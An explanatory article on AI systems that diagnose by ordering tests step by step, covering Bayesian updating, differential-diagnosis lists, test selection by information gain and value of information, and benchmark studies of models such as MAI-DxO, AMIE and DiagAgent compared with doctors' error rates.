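# AI systems that order medical tests and diagnose from the results: how errors spread and what makes them safe

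## How diagnosis by successive tests works, and which AI systems do it

Doctors usually diagnose in several steps. They start from a complaint and a few facts, think of several diseases that could be responsible, order a test that might tell those diseases apart, and think again when the result comes back. Medical AI models typically take in all of a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans at once and return a diagnosis, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). A staged diagnostic system is an AI system that follows the doctor's sequence, proposing diagnoses, ordering tests and then diagnosing from their results.

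### The loop and its stages

*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a Swiss hospital network that includes every stage of diagnosis by successive tests. A patient who had been living independently came to hospital after two weeks of mental decline. Two weeks earlier, an MRI scan after a fall had shown damage to small blood vessels and possible vascular dementia. Dementia was therefore an obvious candidate for the differential diagnosis, the ranked list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings. The emergency team decided against a new scan. The next morning, during physiotherapy, the patient twice froze and twitched. Doctors attempted a spinal tap to sample the spinal fluid, but it failed. The patient got worse over the next two days, so they repeated the scan and the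 spinal tap, but neither explained the decline. They then recorded the brain's electrical activity with an EEG, which showed the discharges typical of epilepsy. The patient improved rapidly on an anti-seizure drug.

The EEG was the decisive test here, meaning a test whose result settles the case by confirming the true disease or excluding its main rival. Everything before it was a round of the same loop:

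| Stage | What it works from | What it passes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listing diagnoses | The complaint, the history, the physical examination | A ranked list of diseases, ideally with a probability for each |
| Choosing tests | The ranked list | An order for one or more tests |
| Reading results | The image, sample or measurement | A finding, such as "no bleeding on the scan" |
| Revising | The old list and the new finding | A new ranked list |
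| Stopping | The new list | A final diagnosis, or a request for another round |

Each stage depends heavily on what the previous stage passed on. The doctor or program chooses tests to distinguish between the diseases on the list, so a disease missing from the list is tested for only by chance.

The loop has no natural end. According to the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a US study of diagnostic error, clinicians keep asking whether they have gathered enough information, and they can start treatment before they are certain, once they have reduced the uncertainty enough to choose the next step in care. The response to treatment is also evidence, as in the Swiss case, where the response to the drug supported the diagnosis. The same study found that chemical and microscopic analysis in the laboratory contributes little to diagnostic error. The weak points of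 testing are mostly outside the laboratory, and a key one is choosing and ordering the right test, because there are thousands of tests and no generalist knows them all.

### What one result does to a probability

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a test separates people who have a disease from people who don't. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. A doctor who has a result wants to know how likely the disease is now (the post-test probability), which depends partly on how likely it was before the test (the pre-test probability). Bayes' rule combines the pre-test probability with the test's sensitivity and specificity to give the post-test probability.

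Take 1,000 patients with the same complaint, of whom 100 have the disease, so that the pre-test probability is 10%. The test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of the 100 patients with the disease, 90 test positive and 10 test negative. Of the 900 without it, 810 test negative and 90 test positive. That makes 180 positive results, half of them from people who are ill, so a positive result gives a post-test probability of 50%. There are 820 negative results, 10 of them from people who are ill, so a negative result gives about 1.2%. As a formula, with $p$ for the pre-test probability:

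$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

So a positive result from a fairly good test doesn't settle whether the patient has the disease. The National Academies cite studies in which clinicians mistook a false positive HIV screening result in a low-risk patient for proof of infection.

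When tests are done in sequence, the post-test probability from one becomes the pre-test probability for the next. The calculation is easiest in odds: a positive result from this test multiplies the odds of disease by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), and a negative one divides them by 9. The patient in the example starts at odds of 1 to 9, moves to 1 to 1 after one positive result, and reaches 9 to 1, or 90%, after a positive result from a second test of the same quality. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent. If the same harmless condition can cause false positives on both, the second positive result raises the odds by much less than a factor of 9.

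The first estimate also matters a great deal. Had it been 1% instead of 10%, the same two positive results would have raised the probability of disease to about 8% and then 45%. A disease that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the tests show, because the rule only multiplies.

### From Bayesian programs to language models

Researchers had turned this arithmetic into software by the late 1960s. Gorry (1967), in *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, described an interactive program that selected tests for its user to perform and took the results into account. Gorry and Barnett (1968) presented the approach to medical readers in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*. Their program had an "information structure" that held the medical knowledge, an "inference function" that used this knowledge to interpret the patient's signs and symptoms, and a "test selection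 function" that repeatedly re-estimated the value of each remaining test. Borst explained in a later commentary that the knowledge was a set of probabilities, to which the inference function applied Bayes' rule. The program weighed the risk of making a diagnosis now against the cost of testing further. It handled every step of the loop except carrying out the tests, which a human had to do.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bayesian expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s reached the level of specialists in fields such as pathology and trauma care. (Eric Horvitz, who co-wrote the paper, worked on several of those systems.) They did not spread, mainly because building them took so much labour. Experts had to supply detailed figures for how often each finding occurs in each disease. A program covering 100 diseases and 200 findings needs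 20,000 such figures, plus more to account for findings that tend to occur together. This was feasible for a system covering one organ, but not for one meant to diagnose any patient who came to a clinic.

Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, removed that bottleneck. They accept a case described in ordinary words and can name diseases and tests across all of medicine without anyone filling in a table. But the probabilities are no longer written down where a doctor could look them up and correct them.

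For some years researchers tested these models mainly on exam questions and finished case summaries. In one test of AMIE, Google's diagnostic model, researchers put the information from each difficult *New England Journal of Medicine* case into one prompt and asked for ten candidate diagnoses. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft instead turned 304 cases from the same journal into stepwise exercises. The solver, a model or a doctor, sees two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask a question, order a specific test, or commit to a diagnosis. A separate model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the solver asks for it. In October 2026 *Science* published a study from this line of work. Reuters reported that Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on more than 300 unusual cases in the study.

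### A chain, an agent or a panel

Developers can build the loop in three ways, and the choice affects where errors arise and how visible they are.

In a fixed chain, models do separate jobs in an order the developers set in advance. One model might read a chest X-ray, another might combine that reading with blood values into a probability for each disease, and a third might recommend the follow-up test. Each model passes on a label or a number, so engineers can test each model on its own. But any finding the output leaves out is lost to the later models. For example, an X-ray model that outputs only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" can't report a suspicious shadow on a rib.

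An agent is a single language model that runs the whole loop and decides what to do next. Nori and colleagues ran fifteen then-current models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek this way, with little more than an instruction to ask questions and order tests until ready to diagnose. The model has the whole conversation available at every step, so less information is lost between stages than in a chain, but any early wrong guess also remains in the conversation.

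A panel splits the same work into roles, such as keeping the list of possible diseases, picking tests and arguing against the leading diagnosis. Several models can share the roles, or one model can play them all, as in Microsoft's MAI-DxO, where one model plays five doctors. When one model plays every role, all the roles rely on the same medical knowledge.

Real systems combine these designs. For example, an agent can use a specialised image model to read a scan, which creates a short chain within the agent.

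### How often doctors get it wrong

A staged system has to be compared with doctors, whose error rate is hard to estimate. *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) compares the best US estimates of diagnostic error: 7.2% of hospital inpatients (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 9.8), 5.2% in emergency departments (3.6 to 8.0) and 6.3% in primary care (6.1 to 6.5). The inpatient figure counts only errors that caused harm. The OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* estimates that up to 15% of diagnoses are inaccurate, delayed or wrong.

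In the Swiss study, Marx and colleagues reviewed the records of 347 medical inpatients and found a diagnostic error in 52, which is also 15%. The errors harmed 43 patients, or about 12% of those reviewed, well above the American 7.2%. Some of the gap may be a matter of judgement. The two reviewing doctors disagreed at first about 48 patients, and after discussion the team counted 32 of those as errors, more than half of the 52 patients with an error.

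Serious harm is easier to define than error, since death and permanent disability are harder to dispute. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimated this harm for 15 dangerous diseases, including stroke, sepsis and lung cancer. It multiplied the number of new cases of each disease by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late and by the share of patients seriously harmed as a result. Across the dangerous vascular diseases, infections and cancers studied, doctors missed or delayed the diagnosis in 11.1% of cases, and 4.4% ended in death or permanent disability. Scaled up to all diseases, the estimate was 795,000 people killed or permanently disabled each year in the United States, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. Newman-Toker has since raised the figure to about 909,000 to reflect more recent numbers of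 patient visits.

That total is probably too high. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, point out that every calculation in it uses one average, 30.8% of errors leading to serious harm, which comes from five studies with 374 harmed patients between them. Two of the five were surveys that asked doctors to recall an error, and people tend to recall the bad ones. The estimate also treats a missed secondary diagnosis as being as dangerous as a missed main one. Counting only main diagnoses brings the total down to 549,000, and Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues think that roughly half a million is closer to the truth. Other evidence suggests a higher number. Reviews of old records miss many harmful errors. At two hospitals, researchers who followed emergency patients forward in time found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events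 as record review had. The 2023 estimate also leaves out false alarms and the harm from treating diseases that patients did not have. Half a million to a million serious harms a year is a fair reading of this evidence.

Error rates also differ widely between diseases. Doctors miss only 1 to 2% of heart attacks, after decades of effort on chest pain, whereas emergency departments misdiagnose stroke about 11 times as often as heart attack. A system that beats the average doctor on one disease may be no better than doctors on another. Doctors' benchmark scores also don't measure their performance in ordinary care. The 21 physicians whom Nori and colleagues recruited solved only 20% of the journal's cases, but the journal picks difficult cases, and the physicians had to work without search engines.

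Human errors also cluster early in the loop. In 40 of the 52 Swiss patients, the doctors considered the correct diagnosis late or never, and in 31 they ordered a needed test late or never.

### Choosing evidence and being given it

Suppose an AI model receives the complete record of the Swiss patient with epilepsy, including the twitching, the scans, the spinal fluid and the EEG, and it diagnoses epilepsy. This is a much easier task than the doctors had, because somebody had already thought of ordering an EEG. The presence of a test in a record is a clue to what the person who ordered it suspected. A missing result can also be a clue. When Nori and colleagues first built their gatekeeper, it replied "Not Available" to requests for tests that the published case did not mention. They found that this reply revealed to the solver that it was on the wrong track, so they changed the gatekeeper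 to give a realistic made-up result instead.

A system that chooses its own evidence gets no such help. It has to suspect epilepsy, or at least see a reason to order an EEG, while dementia is still near the top of its list. If it doesn't, it never orders the EEG and reasons, perhaps quite well, from an incomplete record. A high score on complete records is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model will do when it has to order the tests. This failure can be mistaken for efficiency. In the benchmark, weaker models tended to spend less on tests because they thought of fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the rest.

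## The first list of possible diagnoses

A staged diagnostic system usually has little information when it produces its first list. In an emergency department it may have only the triage record, which a nurse fills in to decide how soon a doctor should see the patient. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on such records from a Boston hospital. Each record held the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, an urgency score, the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) gave Google's AMIE much more information, with a written history of about 1,000 words per case. In *DynamicDx* (2026), the model has only the frames of a video when it gives its first list.

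### From a complaint to a ranked list

A language model produces the list as text, one fragment of a word at a time. McDuff and colleagues asked AMIE for ten varied diagnoses, one per line. The ranking is the order in which the model writes the names, so third place doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

The entries also tend to resemble each other. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* tested three older models (Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4) on 104 difficult cases and sorted their answers by chapter of ICD-10, the international catalogue of diseases, whose chapters mostly correspond to organs. On average, 2.4 to 2.7 diagnoses per list shared a chapter, but only 1.2 to 1.4 were in the chapter of the true disease. Because closely related diagnoses tend to be wrong together, a list of them offers less protection than its length suggests.

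Developers can also give the model a fixed list of diagnoses. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, which gives a probability to each of 12 diseases and to "other". A reviewer can inspect these probabilities at every step. In 546 emergency admissions, the true disease ranked first in 71.4% of runs on the history alone and in 93.3% after the tests. But the researchers had selected admissions for those 12 diseases, so the true disease was always on the list. Many patients in an ordinary emergency department have something else, and the best answer the system could give for them is "other".

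### How researchers score a list

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the true disease is first on the list, and top-k accuracy is the share in which it is among the first k. Top-k accuracy matters more at this stage because test results can still move a disease from fifth place to first.

A model's score depends on how near misses are counted. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* version of the Boston study, tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The true disease came first in 52% of cases and appeared somewhere on the list in 78.3%. The latter figure rose to 97.9% when the researchers also accepted diagnoses that were very close or potentially helpful. Doctors judged closeness on a six-point scale, and in the emergency department part of the study, the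 two raters gave the same score to only 54% of the lists.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, replaced this judgement with a calculation. ICD-10 is a tree in which each disease belongs to a category, each category to a section and each section to a chapter. Their method adds to every diagnosis all the groups above it in the tree, then measures the overlap between the model's set $\hat{C}$ and the reference set $C$:

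$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap \hat{C}|}{|\hat{C}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap \hat{C}|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The method averages precision and recall over all cases before combining them. If a single patient has influenza and only category, section and chapter count, a guess of pneumonia scores 0.67 because it shares two of the three groups, the section "influenza and pneumonia" and the chapter of respiratory diseases. A guess of the common cold shares only the chapter and scores 0.33, and migraine shares none and scores 0. In practice the reference is a list of reasonable diagnoses, so irrelevant entries lower the score.

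This changed the rankings a great deal. Among 22 models tested on 730 synthetic patients, the small medical model MediPhi came 20th on top-5 accuracy and second on the new score. But the new score can reward the wrong list. For a woman with bronchiectasis, a disease of widened airways, GPT-4o listed the true disease and scored 0.21, while MediPhi left it out and scored 0.57. In a staged system, a near miss does little harm if it leads to the same test as the true disease. A chest CT scan for suspected lung cancer, for example, would also show bronchiectasis. The ICD-10 tree doesn't capture this. Heart attack and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) are in the same chapter but need different tests to confirm them.

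### The ceiling and the cost of a long list

Let $c$ be the share of cases in which the first list contains the true disease, and $r$ the share of those cases in which the later stages reach it. Let $a$ be the share of the remaining cases in which a later stage adds the missing disease and diagnoses it. Final accuracy is then

$$A = c \times r + (1 - c) \times a$$

If the first list includes the correct disease in 80% of cases and the later stages get 90% of those right, final accuracy is 72% when the later stages can't add a missing disease. Perfect later stages would raise it only to 80%. If the later stages can add missing diseases and correctly diagnose a quarter of the cases the list missed, accuracy rises from 72% to 77%.

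In a fixed chain whose later models only choose among the listed diseases, $a$ is zero. An agent can do better, as one of Bao and colleagues' patients shows. The patient had pain in the upper right abdomen soon after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, Decision2Care put pulmonary embolism, the correct diagnosis, at 0.05 and gallbladder inflammation at 0.89, even though the gallbladder was gone. Its estimate for embolism rose to 0.45 after an abdominal CT scan and to 0.96 after a chest CT scan.

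New information can make the list much more likely to include the true disease. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) split 377 journal cases into about eight successive events each. After the first event, OpenAI's o3 listed the true disease in 27% of cases, and its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points by the fifth. If o3 had kept its first list, it could have solved at most 27% of these cases. But the patients' doctors, not the model, had gathered the later information.

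In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases and found that they often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis. Yet all of the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. The cases supplied the next findings whatever the model had answered, so a poor list did little to harm its final diagnosis. A model also failed a question if it left out one correct option or added one wrong one, so a failed answer could still include the true disease.

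A system could raise its coverage by listing every disease, but then the list would no longer help decide which tests to order. With 20 equally likely diseases, a test for one of them will usually come back negative and leave 19. Longer lists also produce more false positives. Suppose each disease on a list of ten has its own test with 95% specificity, and the tests' errors are independent. The chance that at least one test for the nine wrong diseases comes back positive is $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37%. For a list of 20, it is 62%.

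Longer lists may also be barely more likely to include the true disease. McDuff and colleagues cut AMIE's lists to the number of diagnoses that doctors had given for the same case, typically six. The shorter lists contained the true disease in 59.4% of cases, about the same as the full lists of ten. A broad search can also miss the right test. In one of the journal cases, o1-preview proposed 20 investigations, including genetic tests and a bone marrow biopsy, but not the blood ammonia test that the hospital had used.

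### How good the lists are

The best evidence from ordinary patients is the emergency department part of Brodeur and colleagues' study. They randomly selected 76 patients whom the Boston hospital had admitted to a general ward or intensive care. At each of three points, OpenAI's o1 and two specialists in internal medicine each listed up to five diagnoses from the records available at the time. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who or what had produced them. The table gives the share of lists that included the exact diagnosis or something very close.

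| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, that is 51 patients for the model, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, the model was ahead of the better physician by only two patients. Some of the improvement over time probably came from reading the emergency doctor's reasoning, which was in the later records. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to write second opinions, not to make decisions in real time. The physicians also weren't emergency specialists. Still, this is good evidence that a model can produce a better first list than a competent doctor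 from the same short record, and newer models have since overtaken o1, which dates from 2024.

McDuff and colleagues used harder cases and an older model. Twenty internists worked on 302 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, first unaided and then with either internet search or AMIE. Their lists contained the true disease in 33.6% of cases unaided, 44.5% with search and 51.8% with AMIE. AMIE alone reached 59.1%, without the images and tables that the doctors had. The doctors tended to keep their own first ideas, which may explain why they did worse with AMIE than AMIE did alone. These cases are carefully written up with enough clues for a specialist to solve them, and no such write-up exists when a patient arrives.

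Strong models rarely miss a disease for lack of knowledge about it. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* classified the causes of 928 wrong answers about patients with gastrointestinal symptoms. Missing knowledge explained 4.2% of GPT-4o's errors and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In most of the other errors, the models had ignored or misread clues.

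### Errors that enter before the model reasons

Some clues never reach the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this loss in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios and had to decide what care to seek and name the conditions that might be responsible. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search.

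When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The transcripts show that accuracy was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of cases during the conversations, well below their score when given the full text. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information needed for the diagnosis, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Second, some users failed to pick out the right suggestion from the model's reply. A staged system that takes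 its history from a patient could still miss conditions because of missing information, even if no patient has to interpret its list. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a high score on complete scenarios can't show whether they do.

Missing normal findings seem to matter less. When Buckley and colleagues removed findings such as "no swollen lymph nodes" from journal cases, top-1 accuracy fell by only 2 to 3 points. However, those cases contained much more other detail than a triage note does.

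A label in the record can also mislead a model into counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a 70-year-old man has pain in his side, and the triage nurse writes "kidney stone" because of it. If the odds of a stone were 1 to 4 before considering the pain, and the pain multiplies them by 3, they become 3 to 4, or 43%. If the model treats the nurse's label as separate evidence and multiplies by 3 again, it gets 9 to 4, or 69%, with no new evidence. Copying the label makes this worse, since three notes that repeat one guess can look like three opinions. The Swiss patient's "possible vascular dementia" was a label of this kind.

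Models seem to rely on what doctors have already written. Buckley and colleagues gave their system, CaBot, the referral letters of 72 patients with rare or undiagnosed diseases, and it named the specific disease or gene in 63.9% of cases. In 26 cases where the letter didn't mention the diagnosis, the figure was 30.8%. Those patients may also have been harder to diagnose, so the letters probably don't account for the whole gap.

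### The diseases a safe list must contain

How often a list includes the true disease is a poor measure of safety. Suppose 1,000 people have a sudden headache and 50 of them have a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. A system that lists only harmless causes could include the true cause for 95% of these patients and miss every haemorrhage. Two participants in Bean and colleagues' study described this condition to a chatbot in very similar words. The chatbot correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

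Models' advantage over doctors is much less clear when it comes to listing serious conditions. Brodeur and colleagues checked o1-preview's first lists for 18 teaching cases against the "cannot-miss" diagnoses that doctors had agreed on. The typical list contained 92% of them, but a quarter of the lists contained 62% or less. o1-preview didn't do significantly better than GPT-4, senior doctors or trainees, although 18 cases are too few to rule out a real difference. In Bean and colleagues' study, the control group was 1.57 times as likely as the chatbot users to name a serious "red flag" condition.

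Top-k accuracy can't detect such an omission when the patient turns out to have something else. One of Lim and colleagues' patients, a woman with osteoporosis, violent coughing and severe chest pain, had a broken rib. Two models failed to give the exact diagnosis, so both scored zero on top-5 accuracy. But only one of them had listed heart attack, and the list without it is more dangerous for the next patient with the same complaint.

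A safe first list therefore needs dangerous diseases that fit the complaint as well as the likely ones, and it should mark them separately so that a low rank doesn't remove them. Including every dangerous disease would make the list too long to direct the tests. A rough rule is to include a disease if its probability multiplied by the harm of missing it is greater than the harm and cost of the test that would exclude it. A disease with a 1% probability therefore belongs on the list if missing it would be more than 100 times as bad as doing the test. For the man with pain in his side, a ruptured aortic aneurysm easily meets that standard, so it should stay on the list with the kidney stone until a scan shows that his aorta is intact.

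## Choosing the next test

Once a staged diagnostic system has a list of possible diseases, it has to pick a test. A common rule is to pick the one that is expected to remove the most uncertainty about which disease the patient has.

### Expected information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If disease $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy of the list, in bits, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

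Entropy is zero when one disease has a probability of 100%, and a 50:50 choice between two diseases has an entropy of one bit. The expected information gain of a test is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it, where each possible result $r$ counts in proportion to its probability:

$$\text{gain} = H_{\text{before}} - \sum_r P(r)\, H_{\text{after } r}$$

Suppose a patient has disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The entropy of the diagnosis is 1.485 bits. The hospital has a perfect test for A and a perfect test for C.

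| Test and result | Chance of this result | What remains possible | Entropy left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A positive | 50% | A | 0 |
| A negative | 50% | B 60%, C 40% | 0.971 |
| C positive | 20% | C | 0 |
| C negative | 80% | A 62.5%, B 37.5% | 0.954 |

The test for A lowers the entropy to 0.485 bits on average, a gain of 1 bit of information. The test for C lowers it to 0.763 bits, a gain of 0.72. The test for A is more informative because its result is equally likely to be positive or negative, whereas the test for C will probably come back negative.

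The accuracy of the test matters as much as the ranking. If the test for A had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it would yield only 0.53 bits, and the perfect test for C would be more informative.

### When the less informative test is the right one

Information gain doesn't account for how much harm each disease does. Suppose A and B clear up without treatment, while C is often fatal but treatable. Untreated C does 100 units of harm, treated C does 10, and treating someone for C when they don't have it does 30.

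Without a test, the better policy is to treat nobody, which does 20 units of harm on average (0.2 × 100), compared with 26 for treating everybody. With the test for C, doctors treat only the patients who have it, and the average harm drops to 2 units. With the test for A, doctors learn that half the patients have A and need no treatment. The other half have a 40% chance of C, and treating them all does 22 units of harm on average, compared with 40 for treating none, so the average across all patients is 11. The test for C therefore prevents 18 units of harm and the test for A prevents 9, although the test for A is more informative.

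This quantity is the value of information. If $L(a)$ is the harm that follows from action $a$, then

$$\text{value} = \min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)] - \sum_r P(r)\, \min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a) \mid r] - \text{cost of the test}$$

A test's price, complications and delay all reduce its value. If the test for C is a biopsy that does 10 units of harm, its value falls to 8, and a harmless blood test for A becomes the better first step. Delay can have the same effect. If the result for C takes three days, and each day adds 20 units of harm for a patient who has C, waiting does 12 units of harm on average and the test's value falls to 6.

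A test that can't change the treatment has no value, however informative it is. Once doctors have excluded C, a perfect test to tell A from B would provide 0.95 bits of information but wouldn't help the patient, because the treatment is the same for both.

### When the true disease is not on the list

Now suppose the patient has a fourth disease, D, which the system never listed. The tests for A and C both correctly come back negative. Only B is left on the list, so its probability rises to 100% and the entropy falls to zero, even though the patient doesn't have B.

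A test for B would expose the mistake. But the system already treats B as certain, so the expected gain from testing for it is zero, and a system that follows the rule will never order the test.

Reserving some probability for "something else" helps. With 10% set aside, the list starts at 45% for A, 27% for B, 18% for C and 10% for everything else. After the two negative results, B stands at 73% and "something else" at 27%, and a perfect test for B would gain 0.84 bits. If that test is negative too, the disease isn't on the list. The system still can't calculate which test to order next until it lists more diseases, because tests have no defined sensitivity or specificity for an unnamed disease.

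### Prompting a model, or making it calculate

Most systems built on language models skip this arithmetic. Their developers prompt the model to choose tests that distinguish between the leading diagnoses. In MAI-DxO, for example, one simulated doctor picks tests and another monitors the cost. The model can request anything in free text. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) instead makes the model choose from a fixed set of evidence types, on the grounds that clinicians can audit such choices more easily.

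Prompted models may not adapt their choice of tests much to the patient. In *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) allowed GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini three test results per patient in datasets on hepatitis C, diabetes and chronic kidney disease. When the models chose the tests by ordinary reasoning, they strongly favoured the three they had named as best before receiving any patient data, and for diabetes they chose almost no others.

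The alternative that they built, ACTMED, makes the model do the calculation. For each available test, the language model invents several plausible results for this patient and estimates the probability of disease after each. ACTMED then measures how far each result would move the estimate from its present value $p$ to a new value $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL} = q \log \frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \log \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

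It averages this over the invented results, divides by a cost term and recommends the test with the highest score.

If the probabilities obey Bayes' rule, the average divergence equals the expected information gain. A language model's estimates may not obey it, and then the choice of formula matters. For example, if a result raises the probability of a disease from 5% to 50%, entropy rises from 0.29 bits to 1, which counts as a loss of information. The divergence is 1.2 bits, which reflects how much the result changed the estimate. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues chose divergence because entropy can favour a worthless test that leaves a confident but wrong estimate unchanged.

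In one hepatitis case, the test for the liver enzyme AST scored highest at 0.316, and the test for ALT, another liver enzyme, scored 0.172. After the AST result came in, the score for ALT dropped to 0.014. The two tests give much the same information, so the ALT test was no longer worth ordering.

ACTMED was more accurate than prompted selection on hepatitis and diabetes, while kidney disease was easy enough that every method did well. It was also more accurate than the same models given all the results, which suggests that irrelevant results can mislead a model. When up to three tests were allowed, a stopping rule based on the same score brought the average to about two or fewer in most settings. Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged 94.5% of ACTMED's decisions reasonable.

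The experiments were small, with about 1,000 patients in total, and each problem was a yes-or-no question about one disease. ACTMED takes the list of diseases as given, so it cannot correct a list that leaves out disease D. Every test in the experiments also had the same cost, and the score has no term for the harm of missing a disease. In the first example, a system using an exact information score would choose the test for A even when C is deadly.

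### Training in a simulated clinic

Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many sequences of tests and training makes the high-scoring sequences more likely. Hospital records are poorly suited to this training because they contain only the results of tests that somebody ordered. If the model chooses a different test, the records have no result for it.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues got around this in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) by training a simulator called DiagGym on 114,239 patient records from the MIMIC-IV hospital database. DiagGym is a language model that receives a patient's history, earlier results and true diagnosis, and writes a plausible result for whatever test the agent requests. Three physicians reviewed 100 of its simulated cases, and in 95 of them at least two physicians found the case medically coherent.

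The agent, DiagAgent, doesn't see the diagnosis. It orders one test after another in DiagGym until it commits to an answer, and then receives the reward

$$R = r_{\text{diagnosis}} + 0.5 \times r_{\text{tests}} + r_{\text{turns}}$$

The first term is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise. The second is the overlap, measured by F1 score, between the agent's tests and a reference list drawn from the real record. The score falls when the agent misses a listed test or orders an unlisted one. The third term is 0.1 if the agent finishes within 12 turns.

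Qiu and colleagues compared several ways of training the same 14-billion-parameter model on 750 cases from the same database:

| Training | Correct diagnoses | Share of reference tests ordered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.9% | 17.1% |
| Imitating the records | 47.6% | 50.5% |
| Reinforcement, diagnosis reward only | 58.3% | 37.7% |
| Reinforcement, full reward (DiagAgent) | 62.7% | 52.1% |

The model that imitated the records ordered nearly as many of the reference tests as DiagAgent, but its diagnostic accuracy was 15 percentage points lower. An agent rewarded only for its diagnosis ordered far fewer of those tests and was still almost 11 points more accurate than the imitator. So how closely an agent's tests match those doctors ordered is a weak indicator of whether the tests were useful.

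The simulator may account for some of the gain. DiagGym is given the diagnosis before it writes a result, so its results could point to the disease more clearly than real ones do, and DiagAgent was trained on such results. A test with real results provides the most reassuring evidence. Given a patient's record up to some point, DiagAgent named a test that appeared later in the record 68.5% of the time, while general-purpose models stayed below 30%. On cases from three other sources, the gap was smaller (65.3% for DiagAgent and 52.1% for GPT-4o). DiagAgent's lead in full simulated diagnosis also shrank on those cases, from about 11 points to under 4 (63.8% against 60.1% for Claude Sonnet 4). Some of its advantage probably came from learning the testing patterns in one database.

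A more basic problem with the reward is that all correct diagnoses earn the same amount. If the agent in the example of A, B and C can order one perfect test before it must answer, it will be right 80% of the time after the test for A and 70% after the test for C. The diagnosis reward therefore favours the test for A over the test for C, however deadly C is. The reward also leaves out treatment. In one case of a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, DiagAgent correctly ordered a pregnancy test and an ultrasound for an unstable patient but didn't call for resuscitation or alert the surgeons. Qiu and colleagues regard emergency care as outside DiagAgent's job, so a deployed system would need someone else to provide it.

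Nor does the reward include a price. Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDPR*, point out that a score based only on the final diagnosis rates a wasteful series of tests as highly as an efficient one. Their method subtracts penalties:

$$U = \text{correct} - \lambda_1 \times \text{tests} - \lambda_2 \times \text{price} - \lambda_3 \times \text{unavailable requests}$$

Peng and colleagues' method finds the points where the model is uncertain which action to take, simulates the alternatives for a few steps, and rewards the chosen action if it does better than their average. They report higher accuracy with fewer and cheaper tests. The formula still has no term for complications or for how dangerous a missed disease is.

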